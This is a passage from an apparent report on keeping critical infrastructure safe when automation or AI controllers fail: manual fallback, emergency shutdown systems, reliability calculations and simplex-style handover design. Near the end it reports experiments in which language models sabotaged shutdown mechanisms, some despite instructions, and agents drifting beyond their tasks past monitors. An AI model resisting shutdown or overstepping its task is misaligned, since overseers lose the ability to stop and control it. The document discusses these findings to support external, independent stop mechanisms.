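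The result is reassuring for a grid that loses remote control of a few dozen power sources, but less so for one that depends on an AI to balance supply and demand every second. Crews can drive to substations and close breakers, but they cannot adjust thousands of batteries by hand as the frequency changes. Each battery would need a local rule to fall back on, as in the earlier grid example.

The attackers also reached a combined heat and power plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that the attack on the plant's control systems began at about 7 am. According to the plant's staff, the attackers switched its industrial controllers to "stop" and locked them with a password. The steam turbine and the system that treats water for the plant's own use shut down.

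The staff began recovery at about 7:30. They reset the controllers to factory settings and loaded backup copies of the control programs. The outage was short, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity. Here the fallback was a saved copy of the automation, which is often easier to keep than a crew that can run a turbine by hand. An operator cannot keep such a copy of an AI model that runs only on the provider's servers.

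The plant's staff recovered even though their first diagnosis was wrong. Because maintenance was under way that day, they assumed a contractor's engineers had made a mistake. The Polish backups were sound, so restoring them helped whatever the cause, whereas Knight Capital increased its losses by restoring old software based on a wrong diagnosis. Restoring the backups was still risky because the attackers stayed in the network until about 10:10 and could have stopped the controllers again. Resetting the controllers also erased their logs, which made the later investigation harder.

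### Norsk Hydro's paper orders

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees, had to work without most of its computers for weeks in 2019. Early on 19 March, ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) began spreading through its network. According to BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom*, a worker at its operations centre in Hungary noticed the attack after about two hours and took the entire network offline. He was following a written procedure of the kind Knight lacked.

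The company did not pay. The loss of computers affected some divisions much more than others. Power generation and the production of alumina, the raw material for aluminium, ran normally. A week after the attack, the smelters and rolling mills were also producing as normal, though with more manual work. The worst-hit division was Extruded Solutions, which presses aluminium into shapes such as window frames for more than 30,000 customers.

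| Date in 2019 | Output of Extruded Solutions |
|---|---|
| 21 March | 50 per cent of capacity |
| 26 March | 70–80 per cent in three of its units; the fourth, Building Systems, almost at a standstill |
| 12 April | 85–90 per cent, measured by the value it added |

The first figure comes from Insurance Journal (2019) and the others from updates by Hydro itself.

Extruded Solutions suffered most because its staff lacked information. An extrusion plant makes whatever its customers have ordered, unlike a smelter, which makes much the same metal every day. At the company's plant in Cressona, Pennsylvania, workers relied on software to know what to make and which of more than 50,000 dies, the steel plates that shape the metal, to use. Without it, the presses could still run, but nobody knew what to put in them. The manager asked customers to send their orders again, printed them using old computers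 from storage and had sales staff carry the paper to the factory floor.

Plants with printed records had an easier start. Hydro's *Employees find creative solutions in response to cyber-attack* describes a sales manager in Belgium who happened to print the entire order book a few hours before anyone identified the attack. The plant built its manual system around that printout. Staff in Hamburg had prepared by printing a list of 16,000 spare parts months earlier, and their emergency plan worked as hoped. The water utility could likewise keep printed copies of valve positions and a workable pumping schedule for each season.

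*Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* (Briggs, 2019) reports that retired employees who remembered the old paper system volunteered to come back. An operator cannot count on this for long after it automates, because the people who once did the work by hand grow older and move away. Norsk Hydro's chief information officer, Jo De Vliegher, also credited employees who worked overtime and took on different jobs. He thought the attack could have been "lethal" for a company whose staff were less willing.

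Working this way was expensive. Hydro first estimated the cost of the opening week at 300–350 million Norwegian kroner, mostly from lost sales and margins in Extruded Solutions. It later put the total at around 800 million, while Briggs puts it at nearly $71 million. Insurance covered part of the loss, including 187 million kroner that Hydro recognised in the fourth quarter of 2019. The manual procedures kept customers from leaving and probably saved the company far more than they cost. But a factory can also make up some lost production later, whereas a water company cannot make up for an interruption by delivering the water days afterwards.

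### Whether skill survives

Ukraine's dispatchers had been making decisions about their network until the afternoon of the attack. If an AI makes those decisions for several years, its operators may be less able to take over. The most direct evidence is the colonoscopy study mentioned in the first section.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before they introduced AI and the three months after. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4 per cent). They had an average of 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

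The drop is unlikely to be chance alone, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The cause is much less certain. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect what they find. The effect remained after adjusting for known differences between the patients, but there may have been unrecorded ones.

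Another figure from the same study is also a reason for caution. Healthcare in Europe's *Using AI support makes endoscopists lose skills, study finds* gives the detection rate with the AI switched on as 25.3 per cent, which is lower than the doctors had achieved without it a few months earlier. AI usually raises detection. In 44 trials that Zhou cites, the rate was 44.7 per cent with it and 36.7 per cent without. Something else, such as a change in the mix of patients, may therefore have reduced detection at the Polish centres that winter, and it may also explain part of the apparent loss of skill.

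Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time in a 28-year career. Zhou mentions an eye-tracking study in which people's eyes moved around the screen less when an AI was helping. A doctor used to waiting for the software to mark a growth may search less actively on the days without it. According to Fortune (2025), Marcin Romańczyk, one of the study's leaders, suspected this kind of over-reliance and told reporters the result had surprised him. That habit might disappear after a few days of unassisted work, while a lost skill would need retraining.

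Later research has not settled the matter. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study. Other researchers followed doctors using AI for colonoscopy and reported no decline in detection.

The Polish result does not give control rooms a usable number. A doctor has seconds to notice a growth as it crosses a screen, while a water crew usually has longer, works as a team and can consult written procedures. But the crew also has to plan ahead, and research on airline pilots suggests that the ability to do this fades faster than manual skill.

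The doctors also had far more practice working unaided than most control-room staff would get. In the three months after the AI arrived, they performed almost half of their examinations without it (648 of 1,382). If their detection really fell despite that practice, a crew that has not run the pumps by hand for three years could have lost much more skill. The utility can check by having the crew run the pumps by hand.

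### What a drill should measure

Both investigations of the Ukrainian attack recommend exercises. CISA advises operators to practise running or shutting down their equipment safely, on the assumption that the control system is working against them. E-ISAC and SANS add that staff should rehearse cutting off remote access and isolating the control system, and should vary the scenario because the next attack may be different. Most of this advice applies equally well when an AI fails or its provider withdraws it.

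The table suggests how the water utility could test its crew.

| What to measure | How to measure it | What an easier drill could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Staff numbers | Use only the people on duty or on call that night | The crew relied on an expert who happened to be in the building |
| Time to take over | Start without warning and stop the clock when water levels and pressure are steady | Travel to the pumping stations, or a long wait for a manager's permission |
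| Duration | Continue through at least one change of shift | Tiredness, poor handovers and other work that piles up |
| Real disconnection | Cut off the AI's commands, forecasts and displays | The crew was still following the AI's advice |

Utilities can easily underestimate how many staff a long period of manual operation requires. Suppose that running the water system by hand takes three people at a time, one in the control room and two driving between pumping stations. Three people can cover an afternoon's drill, but a full week takes 504 hours of work (three people for 168 hours), or 13 people on 40-hour weeks, with no allowance for illness. A utility with five qualified people could pass the drill comfortably but run out of rested staff within days of a real failure. The Ukrainian companies operated under constraints for at least nine weeks.

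How quickly the crew can take over matters because the reservoirs hold only nine hours of water. If the crew needs four hours to notice the failure, call in colleagues and reach the pumping stations, it has five hours left to get the pumps under control, or less if the AI had already let the reservoirs run low. To decide how early the AI should hand over control, its designers need a measurement of how long the crew takes.

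Managers are most likely to skip the part of the drill where the AI is actually disconnected, since a mistake could leave people without water. Discussing the plan around a table is safer and will reveal some problems, such as an outdated phone list, but not that a valve has rusted in place or that the AI keeps overwriting the crew's settings. The utility could begin by disconnecting the AI in one district on a mild day, with full reservoirs, the automatic protective shutdowns active and the AI ready to take over again. It could then try a whole night, and eventually a week in summer.

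The case of the Polish heat plant is a reason to test backups as well. The utility could load its old control program onto a spare controller and check that it recognises all the pumps, since some may be newer than the program.

A small utility may have trouble paying 13 people to maintain a skill it may never need. It could give them other jobs and have each of them run part of the system by hand for one shift a month. The colonoscopy study suggests that regular practice may not be enough, so the utility should record and compare the results of each drill. If the crew took 40 minutes to steady the pressure in spring and 70 in autumn under similar conditions, it needs more training, even if no customer noticed the difference.

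## Emergency shutdown in process plants

Switching off a refinery or chemical plant can cause the accident the operator wants to prevent. The plant holds flammable or reactive material at high temperature and pressure, and this material keeps its energy when the power goes off. Engineers therefore design separate equipment to bring the plant to a safe state in a set order. The same equipment can protect a plant that an AI controls, because a reactor overheats in the same way whether a person or an AI sets its temperature.

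### Why a plant cannot simply be switched off

In some reactors, two chemicals give off heat as they combine. Pumps circulate cooling water, and a stirrer spreads the heat evenly. If a supervisor cut all the power, the pumps and stirrer would stop while the chemicals kept reacting. The rising temperature would usually speed up the reaction, and pressure could build until the vessel burst.

Planned shutdowns can also go wrong. The Husky refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, exploded on 26 April 2018 while staff were shutting down its catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. Inspectioneering's *CSB Releases Final Report into 2018 Husky Superior Refinery Explosion* (2022) explains that such a unit handles air and flammable hydrocarbons in connected equipment, so staff have to keep the two apart during a shutdown. The refinery's safeguards for this were missing or ineffective.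 Debris punctured an asphalt tank about 200 feet away, and the explosion and fire injured 36 workers. According to Chemical Processing's *CSB* (2023), the staff did not adequately understand the hazards of the shutdown or know about guidance issued after a similar accident elsewhere in 2015.

A 2010 study of refineries found that half of process safety incidents happened during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Releases Safety Digest on Startups and Shutdowns* (2018). These events involve many procedures that staff seldom carry out. A false alarm that shuts down a plant is therefore dangerous as well as expensive, particularly since staff then have to restart it.

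### From alarm to safe state

The table follows a hypothetical reactor that normally runs at 150°C and has begun to lose its cooling.

| Stage | What happens | Reason for the order |
|---|---|---|
| Normal control, about 150°C | The control system opens the cooling valve further | Small disturbances are routine |
| Alarm, 165°C | The operator reduces the feed of chemicals and looks for the fault | There is still time to fix the cause without a full stop |
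| Automatic shutdown, 180°C | Separate safety equipment closes the feed valves and opens an emergency cooling valve; the stirrer keeps running | New material would add heat, and the material already inside has to lose it |
| Cooling down, several hours | Staff watch the temperature and gradually release the pressure | A sudden release could carry hot chemicals out of the vessel |
| Safe state | Staff fill the vessel with nitrogen and switch off the stirrer and pumps | The contents are now too cool to react |

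If the automatic shutdown fails, a relief valve opens before the pressure can burst the vessel, and walls around the reactor contain any spilled liquid. Perez describes these as successive layers, each covering failures the others may miss.

The alarm stage depends on people reading the situation correctly. In 2014, high-pressure alarms sounded at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas. The staff blamed a familiar problem with water in the pipes, but the cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. An automatic shutdown does not need a correct diagnosis because it acts on a measurement such as temperature, but it responds only to the conditions its designers chose to measure.

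An AI controller in this reactor would do the work described in the table's first row. The operator might be able to hand control to a simpler controller before the temperature reached 165°C, but the automatic shutdown at 180°C should work whether or not the handover succeeded.

### Three categories of stop

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three ways to stop a machine.

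A category 0 stop immediately removes power from the parts that move the machine. On a robot arm, each joint then brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path, as Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains. Some machines coast after losing power, so people have to stay clear until they stop moving.

A category 1 stop brings a machine to rest using the machine's own power, then removes that power. ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*, from the manual for an industrial robot controller, describes a system that stops the arm with the robot's motors and cuts their power after about one second.

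A category 2 stop is also controlled but leaves the power on. A robot arm could pause this way while holding a heavy part, ready to continue. But a machine that still has power could start moving again. wenglor's *Stop Category* says that categories 0 and 1 are suitable for a dangerous situation, while category 2 is only for changing the operating mode.

The reactor's shutdown resembles category 1, but takes several hours instead of one second. Some of its parts behave more like category 0, since a feed valve may lose power and close immediately. A requirement to halt "in a safe state", as in the EU AI Act, therefore leaves engineers to decide which parts should lose power and when.

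### The safety instrumented system

A safety instrumented system, like the one that trips the water utility's pump, shuts the reactor down at 180°C. In process plants, these systems normally follow the international standard IEC 61511 and use sensors, logic and valves separate from those of the control system.

This separation matters because a fault in a shared part can disable both systems. If the control system and the safety system used the same thermometer, and it stuck at 150°C, the control system could overheat the reactor while the safety system detected nothing wrong. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* counts a safeguard as an independent layer only if neither the original fault nor the failure of another layer can affect it. Norway's petroleum safety regulator, Havtil, has a similar rule for onshore petroleum facilities.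 Its *Emergency shut-down system* requires that the shutdown system work independently of other systems and that staff be able to trigger it by hand.

The Norwegian rule also requires the system to enter or maintain a safe condition if a fault stops it from working. Plants usually do this by making a loss of power trigger the shutdown. An electric current holds the feed valve open against a spring, so if a wire is cut or the controller fails, the spring closes the valve. The emergency cooling valve springs open instead. Perez notes that this is the dominant practice, although IEC 61511 does not require it. Its main drawback is that a loose wire can shut down a plant that is running normally.

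Engineers reduce both missed and false shutdowns by installing several channels that can each detect the danger and combining their outputs by voting. With one-out-of-two voting, either channel can shut the plant down, so the protection still works if one fails, but a false reading from either stops production. With two-out-of-two voting, both channels must detect the danger, so false shutdowns are rarer, but one dead channel prevents a necessary shutdown. Two-out-of-three voting costs more, but one faulty channel can neither prevent a necessary shutdown nor cause a false one.

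### The chance that a shutdown will fail

The failures that matter most are both dangerous and undetected. A shutdown valve has to move only in an emergency, so if it rusts open, production continues normally and nobody notices until the valve is tested or needed.

Suppose one channel suffers such failures at a rate of 2 per million hours, or about one in 57 years. The operator tests it once a year (8,760 hours) and repairs any fault at once. A failure at a random moment between two tests goes unnoticed for half the interval on average, so the average chance that the channel will fail when needed is:

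failure rate × test interval ÷ 2 = 0.000002 × 8,760 ÷ 2 = 0.0088

The shutdown would fail in about one emergency in 114. If the operator tests the channel only every five years, the average probability of failure rises to 0.044, or about one emergency in 23. The probability grows throughout the interval, even if the plant runs perfectly, and reaches about 8 per cent by the end of the five years.

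A second channel, with either able to stop the plant, seems to solve the problem. The chance that both have failed at a given moment is the square of the chance for one, and its average between tests is:

(failure rate × test interval)² ÷ 3 = 0.0175² ÷ 3 = 0.0001

On this calculation, doubling the equipment makes the shutdown about 86 times more reliable. But it assumes that the two channels fail independently. In practice, the same cold weather may freeze both valves, or one technician may set both sensors wrongly. Engineers use the Greek letter β (beta) for the share of failures with a common cause, which in this calculation disables both channels at once. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, explain how the general safety standard adds these failures to the independent ones. Leaving out repair times and the faults that the system detects by itself, the formula for two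 channels becomes:

((1 − β) × failure rate × test interval)² ÷ 3 + β × failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

With yearly tests, a two-channel shutdown system has a 0.0005 probability of failing when needed if 5 per cent of channel failures have a shared cause. If the share is 12 per cent, the probability is 0.0011, and the system is only about eight times more reliable than a single channel. Shared causes then account for 93 per cent of the remaining risk, so a third or fourth channel of the same type would hardly help.

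| Arrangement | Tested every year | Tested every five years |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.0088 | 0.044 |
| One-out-of-two, no shared causes | 0.0001 | 0.0026 |
| One-out-of-two, 5 per cent shared | 0.0005 | 0.0045 |
| One-out-of-two, 12 per cent shared | 0.0011 | 0.0072 |
| Two-out-of-three, 12 per cent shared | 0.0013 | 0.011 |

At 12 per cent, two channels tested every five years are only slightly more reliable than one channel tested every year. An operator could spend a lot on a second valve and lose most of the benefit by postponing the tests.

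The two percentages come from *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015), which reviewed about 12,000 maintenance records from six oil and gas installations. It proposed 12 per cent for shutdown valves and 15 per cent for gas detectors, compared with 5 and 7 per cent in an earlier industry handbook. The results varied widely, and some installations had recorded no shared failures for certain equipment, so an operator should treat 12 per cent as a starting point and look at its own records. The study still gives good reason to think that earlier calculations were too optimistic.

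Tests also miss some faults. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) includes a class of failures that only a real emergency reveals. A test might show that a valve moves but not that it seals against full pressure. If the yearly test of a single channel finds 90 per cent of hidden failures, and the rest stay hidden until an overhaul every ten years, the average chance of failure rises from 0.0088 to about 0.017.

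Staff can also disable a shutdown system deliberately. Offshore's *Equinor ordered to address safety issues at Snorre, Norne* reports that staff at one facility run by Equinor, the Norwegian oil company, overrode automatic shutdowns for high liquid levels to stabilise the plant and maintain production. The regulator found that the company accepted such overrides in individual cases, and ordered it to make them comply with the rules. The figures in the table do not account for shutdowns that someone has disabled.

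### Chevron Richmond and the authority to stop

At about 3:50 pm on 6 August 2012, an operator at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, found a puddle of oil under a leaking pipe. He saw that staff could not isolate the pipe while the unit was running. His supervisor and the shift team leader considered the leak serious but too small to require a shutdown.

*Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015), a report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, describes how a group at the refinery responded to a leaking pipe. Inspectors told the group that the pipe wall should last until 2016, so the group suspected local damage and considered putting a clamp on the pipe. Firefighters climbed a scaffold and began to strip off the insulation to find the hole, but oil-soaked insulation caught fire. They put out the fire and sprayed the remaining insulation with hoses,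 and the leak became much worse. Managers decided only then to shut down the unit, a process that takes hours.

A cloud of hot vapour engulfed 19 people, then ignited at about 6:30 pm, two hours and forty minutes after the operator found the puddle. All 19 survived, but more than 15,000 local people sought medical treatment in the following weeks. A shutdown begun at 4 pm might not have been complete by 6:30, but no one would have had a reason to work on the leaking pipe while the unit was still running.

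Chevron already gave every worker "Stop Work Authority", the power to halt unsafe work. Some staff recommended a shutdown that afternoon, but nobody formally used the power. One employee told investigators, "I don't want to take any flack for stopping the job myself." The refinery's surveys had found workers less willing to use Stop Work Authority in 2010 than in 2008.

The CSB concluded that companies should not rely on individual courage during an emergency. If shutdown criteria are set in advance, staff only have to decide whether a leak meets them. Chevron later adopted a leak protocol that would require a shutdown in a similar case. Knight Capital needed the same kind of rule for its trading software, though it had minutes to act rather than the hours Chevron had.

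Federal law already required some advance planning. *Operating procedures*, an environmental rule in the Code of Federal Regulations for plants with hazardous chemicals, requires the owner to write down the conditions that call for an emergency shutdown and assign the shutdown to "qualified operators". The federal workplace safety rule has a similar requirement. Other employees may refuse work that they reasonably believe would kill or seriously injure them, but this narrower right does not let them stop the plant.

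After the fire, a state working group recommended changes, and California's refinery rule took effect in October 2017. It gives three powers to people at the site:

- any employee, including a contractor's, may refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm;
- any employee may recommend a partial or complete shutdown to the operator in charge of the unit;
- the qualified operator in charge may order the shutdown.

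The employer must record each recommendation and each shutdown, which makes it harder for a manager to ignore a warning and later deny having heard it. Chevron's workers, though, formally had a broader power already than the right to recommend. The requirement to specify shutdown conditions in advance probably addresses the failure at Richmond more directly, if the conditions cover a small leak from a pipe that staff cannot isolate.

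The rule may still change, because the state proposed amendments in response to a lawsuit by the Western States Petroleum Association and held a hearing in January 2026. The California Department of Industrial Relations describes the amendments as clarifications that would make compliance easier.

Public officials can also stop a plant, but American inspectors usually cannot do so alone. If an inspector finds an imminent danger to workers, the Secretary of Labor has to ask a federal court to intervene. The US environmental regulator can issue its own order for up to sixty days if going to court is impracticable. The EU's Seveso Directive, which covers major chemical hazards, goes further and requires national authorities to prohibit a plant from operating if its safety measures are seriously deficient. Under any of these powers, the plant still has to be shut down in stages, and a US court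 that halts dangerous work must allow the employer to stop "in a safe and orderly manner".

### Triton and attacks on the safety system

In 2017, investigators found malware, later named Triton, in the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. Its makers had designed it to change how the controllers worked. Perez recounts that investigators discovered it only because it accidentally shut down the plant. The controllers entered a failed safe state and stopped the process. In 2020, the US Treasury sanctioned a Russian government research institution that it connected to Triton, though no court has ruled on who was responsible.

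The design that shuts a plant down after a fault worked well here. If the attackers had changed the controllers without causing a fault, the plant could have kept running without protection, as it would with a valve rusted open. The reliability calculation does not cover this danger because it assumes that equipment fails at random. An attacker can choose the moment and disable every channel that runs the same software. Two-out-of-three voting offers little protection if all three controllers accept the same malicious program.

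Engineers need some way to reprogram safety controllers, because the limits may have to change when the process does. An operator can restrict this access, as it would a provider's remote access, and compare the installed program with a trusted copy. A test that simulates 180°C and checks that the valves move would also reveal some tampering, though malware could be designed to behave normally during a test.

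### What carries over to AI

The case for independence is at least as strong for AI as for a conventional controller, because an instruction to accept shutdown is part of the system that the operator may need to stop. Perez cites experiments on thirteen models, with more than 100,000 trials, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs to finish a task. Some did so even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers designed these situations to provoke resistance. In a separate set of more realistic scenarios, models resisted in about 16 per cent of cases. Neither figure measures how often deployed systems resist, but both are reasons to put the stop outside the model, for instance in the conventional software that stores its passwords and carries out its commands.

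A second AI that monitors the first is a weaker safeguard if both run on the same model, because both may make the same error in the same situation, just as two valves of the same type may freeze on the same night. Nobody has a reliable value of β, the fraction of failures that are common to both, for pairs of AI models, so an operator should be cautious about counting the monitor as a separate layer of protection.

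Regular testing is also useful for AI systems, especially for the stop mechanism. Every month and after each update, staff can check that the switch still cuts the AI's link to the valves. Testing the model itself gives less assurance. A valve rusts over time, and a test can find the damage so that staff can repair it. A flaw in a model may be present from release but appear only in an unusual situation, so the model could pass the same test every month for years despite the flaw.

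The sequence of shutdown steps also matters. An AI agent may leave behind scheduled tasks and instructions that other systems have already received. If an operator revokes all the agent's passwords first, nobody may be able to cancel an order placed under its account. It may be better to block new actions, cancel pending ones, save the logs and then revoke the passwords, unless the agent is doing harm so quickly that the operator has to stop everything at once.

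The limit fixed in advance is the hardest part to transfer. If an AI controls only the reactor, engineers can still shut the process down at 180°C, however complex the model is. A general-purpose assistant that answers email, writes software and orders spare parts has no comparable single measurement. The operator can cap its spending or the number of files it deletes, but a harmful email may not exceed any limit. Perez also describes agents that drift beyond their task through steps that each seem reasonable. In one study he cites, a monitor detected about 95 per cent of violations, on average nearly four steps before they happened. This result is promising, but the researchers first had to define what counted as a violation, which is difficult for an assistant that may receive almost any request.

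Restricting such a system's access in advance can partly serve the purpose of a shutdown limit. The plant could let the assistant draft a proposal to raise the reactor's shutdown temperature, but give it no account that can change the safety controller.

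## Designing an AI controller that can be taken out of service

An operator can switch off an AI controller safely if a simpler controller is ready to run the process and takes over while there is still time to recover. A safety instrumented system stops the process itself, which is little help when people need the service all day. When Google let an AI run the cooling of several data centres in 2018, it kept a simpler controller in reserve. Engineers have worked out how early such a handover has to happen. AI agents that use a hosted language model are harder to take out of service, because stopping the model may leave their other activity running.

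### Google's cooling controller

Data centres use fans, pumps and chillers to remove the heat their servers produce. In 2016 Google and DeepMind, the AI company it owns, built a system that recommended settings for this equipment, and staff decided whether to apply them. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) puts the energy savings in the cooling systems at around 40 per cent. But staff found that applying the recommendations took too much effort and asked whether the AI could make the changes itself.

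*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system that resulted. Every five minutes, an AI in the cloud receives readings from thousands of sensors and predicts how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. From billions of possible actions, it discards any in which it has low confidence, then picks those that should use the least energy while staying within safety limits set by the staff. The data centre's local control system checks these instructions against its own limits before carrying them out.

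If the AI breaches a limit, the system automatically switches to a neutral state. Staff can also exit AI mode at any time, and their commands override the AI's. Control then returns to fixed rules like those used in ordinary building automation. The changeover is gradual to avoid sudden changes in equipment settings.

Leaving AI mode was fairly easy because those rules could cool the building by themselves, though they used more energy. Savings under direct AI control rose from 12 per cent at launch to around 30 per cent nine months later, compared with performance before the AI took over. If the old rules still worked as well as before, going back to them at that point would have raised the energy needed for each unit of cooling by about 43 per cent (1 ÷ 0.7). A company can pay for the extra energy for a few weeks, but it would have a harder time if it had used the savings to install more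 servers and no longer had enough electricity to cool them under the old rules.

Google also deliberately gave up some savings by confining the AI to a narrower range of operating conditions than the equipment allowed. This may help explain why direct control saved less than the earlier recommendations, although the two figures may have been measured differently. Gamble and Gao don't report how often staff left AI mode or whether any handover went wrong, so their account is better evidence of how the system was designed than of how reliably it worked.

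Data Centre Magazine (2026) still calls Google's use of machine learning the most visible in data-centre operations, but the 40 per cent saving it reports matches the figure from the recommendation stage. The equipment other operators can buy has changed more since 2018. CISA and ASD's ACSC noted in December 2025 that suppliers increasingly build AI into industrial control devices, some of which may need an internet connection to work. Google owned the data centres and the AI, so it could insist on a local check and keep the old rules. A water utility that buys a pump controller with AI inside has to get both from the supplier. The agencies advise buyers to ask whether a product can run on site without constant access to the supplier's cloud.

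### The simplex architecture

Google's controller closely resembles a design that engineers call the simplex architecture, one form of a broader approach known as runtime assurance. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts:

- a high-performance controller, which does the job well but comes with no guarantee of safety;
- a safe controller, which is simple and can deal with situations that might become dangerous;
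- a monitor, which decides whether the high-performance controller may stay in charge.

Engineers first proposed the design as a way to test new controllers on safety-critical equipment and to update control software while the equipment was running. It therefore works for replacing a controller as well as for stopping one. The water utility could let a new supplier's AI run the pumps while keeping its old control program ready to take over.

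A second copy of the AI would be a poor backup, since it would share the first one's design faults, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out. The backup should work differently, and it can do much less. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this difference in capability as fundamental to the design. The utility's backup could be a set of float switches that keep each reservoir between two levels, regardless of the price of electricity. This would raise the pumping bill but keep customers supplied with water.

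The monitor has to act while the backup can still rescue the situation. Engineers can state this condition with four definitions:

- S is the set of safe states, such as every water level up to 10 m.
- R is the set of recoverable states, from which the safe controller can keep the plant inside S from then on.
- Δ (delta) is the longest delay before the safe controller is in charge, including the time needed to notice the problem.
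- Reach(x, Δ) is every state the plant could enter during that delay, starting from its present state x, whatever the AI commands.

The AI may stay in control only while:

Reach(x, Δ) ⊆ R

The backup must be able to recover from every state that the plant could reach before the handover is complete. It is not enough for the current state to be safe. For example, a nearly full tank with its inlet wide open is safe now, but a minute later it may be in a state that is impossible to recover from.

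The calculation of what the plant could do in three minutes covers whatever the AI commands, so an engineer needs to know how fast the pumps can fill the tank but not how the model makes decisions. The utility can retrain or replace the AI without repeating the calculation, as long as the pumps, pipes and valves stay the same. The calculation must include the effect of the AI's last command, since a valve may still be opening when the monitor intervenes. *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL* (2026) describes a supervisor that counts this effect before the recovery controller takes over.

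An engineer can calculate the reachable states of a single tank by hand, but those of a vehicle or a power network depend on many changing conditions, so a computer may have to calculate them during operation.

### A handover level for a water tank

Suppose a tank must never hold more than 10 m of water. With the inlet fully open and nobody drawing water, the level rises by 0.2 m a minute. The monitor takes up to 3 minutes to detect a problem and switch to the backup. The backup then closes the inlet steadily over 5 minutes, because shutting a large valve suddenly can send a damaging pressure wave through the pipes.

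rise before the backup takes over = 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 m

rise while the inlet closes = 0.2 × 5 ÷ 2 = 0.5 m

handover level = 10 − 0.6 − 0.5 = 8.9 m

The second line divides by two because the flow falls steadily from its maximum to zero and so averages half the maximum. If the level reaches 8.9 m and the AI has the inlet fully open, the water will stop rising at the limit. A real design would leave a further margin for errors in the level gauge.

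The delay before the inlet begins to close matters most in this calculation. If people have to take over and need 30 minutes to do it, the water could rise 6 m before they touch the valve, so the handover level falls to 3.5 m.

| Arrangement | Delay before the inlet starts to close | Handover level |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic switch | 3 minutes | 8.9 m |
| Automatic switch that waits a minute to confirm the reading | 4 minutes | 8.7 m |
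| Automatic switch whose monitor adds up to 5 minutes between checks | 8 minutes | 7.9 m |
| Crew that takes over in half an hour | 30 minutes | 3.5 m |
| Crew that takes over in an hour | 60 minutes | None: even an empty tank could overflow |

If the delay exceeds 47.5 minutes, no handover level is low enough to prevent an overflow. The utility's crew described in the section on manual operation might need four hours to take control, so a float valve that closes the inlet would have to prevent the overflow, and the crew would plan the pumping.

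People are more useful at the lower limit, because a reservoir usually takes hours to empty. The utility's full reservoirs hold nine hours of water, so the AI should hand over to a four-hour crew while they are still at least 44 per cent full. The 40 per cent threshold suggested earlier would leave the crew about 24 minutes short. On a hot day, when water use rises by half, full reservoirs last only six hours and the handover level rises to 67 per cent. The utility must either set a fixed threshold that allows for the hottest day or have the monitor recalculate the threshold as demand changes.

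The utility also has to decide when the AI may resume control. If it did so as soon as the water level fell below 8.9 m, it might fill the tank again, and control could pass back and forth every few minutes. The utility could set a lower level for the AI's return, such as 8 m, or require a staff member to approve the return, as EU rules do for a trading system that has hit its limit on repeated executions.

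The backup controller's abilities determine how much freedom the AI can have. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, explain that a cautious estimate of the recoverable states tightly restricts the AI. They instead keep several backup controllers and choose among them according to the situation, which enlarges the set of states the system can recover from. In path-following tests with mobile robots, the system stayed safe after they introduced faults, and it also kept an AI that had learned by copying another controller within safe limits. A safety filter, by contrast, leaves the AI in charge and corrects its individual commands, but Jäger and colleagues note that such filters can cause chattering, or rapid switching between commands.

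A robot can often stop and wait for help, but the utility's backup may have to run for weeks. Even with a proof that the backup can stop the tank overflowing tonight, the utility has to test separately whether the backup can supply the city through August.

The monitor also needs accurate information, so it should have its own sensor, as a reactor's safety system does. Getting that information is harder in autonomous vehicles, where a monitor cannot react to an obstacle that the vehicle has failed to recognise. *Synergistic Simplex* therefore applies the design to perception, so that the learned system and the safety system work together to recognise what is around them.

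### Five places to halt an agent

The equipment that makes an AI agent's decisions may be far from the equipment that carries them out. Suppose the water utility uses an agent for maintenance. A language model on the provider's servers reads fault reports and decides how to respond. A program on the utility's own server carries out those decisions by ordering parts, booking crews and changing the pump timetable.

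| Where to halt the agent | What stops | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | New decisions by that model | Scheduled tasks, orders already placed, and a second model if the program switches to one automatically |
| The program that carries out actions | New actions through that program | Other copies of the program and tasks it has passed to other systems |
| Passwords and access keys | New logins with those credentials | Sessions already open and accounts the utility has forgotten |
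| Network connection | Commands sent over that connection | Work on the local server and traffic over any other connection |
| Computing hardware | Everything on that machine, including unrelated services | Copies on other machines; the pumps follow their last timetable |

The program is usually the best place for the utility to start a shutdown, because the utility owns it and can reach it without the provider's help. Blocking access to the model does not cancel work the agent has already scheduled. For example, a crew it booked for tomorrow morning will still close the valve it was told to close.

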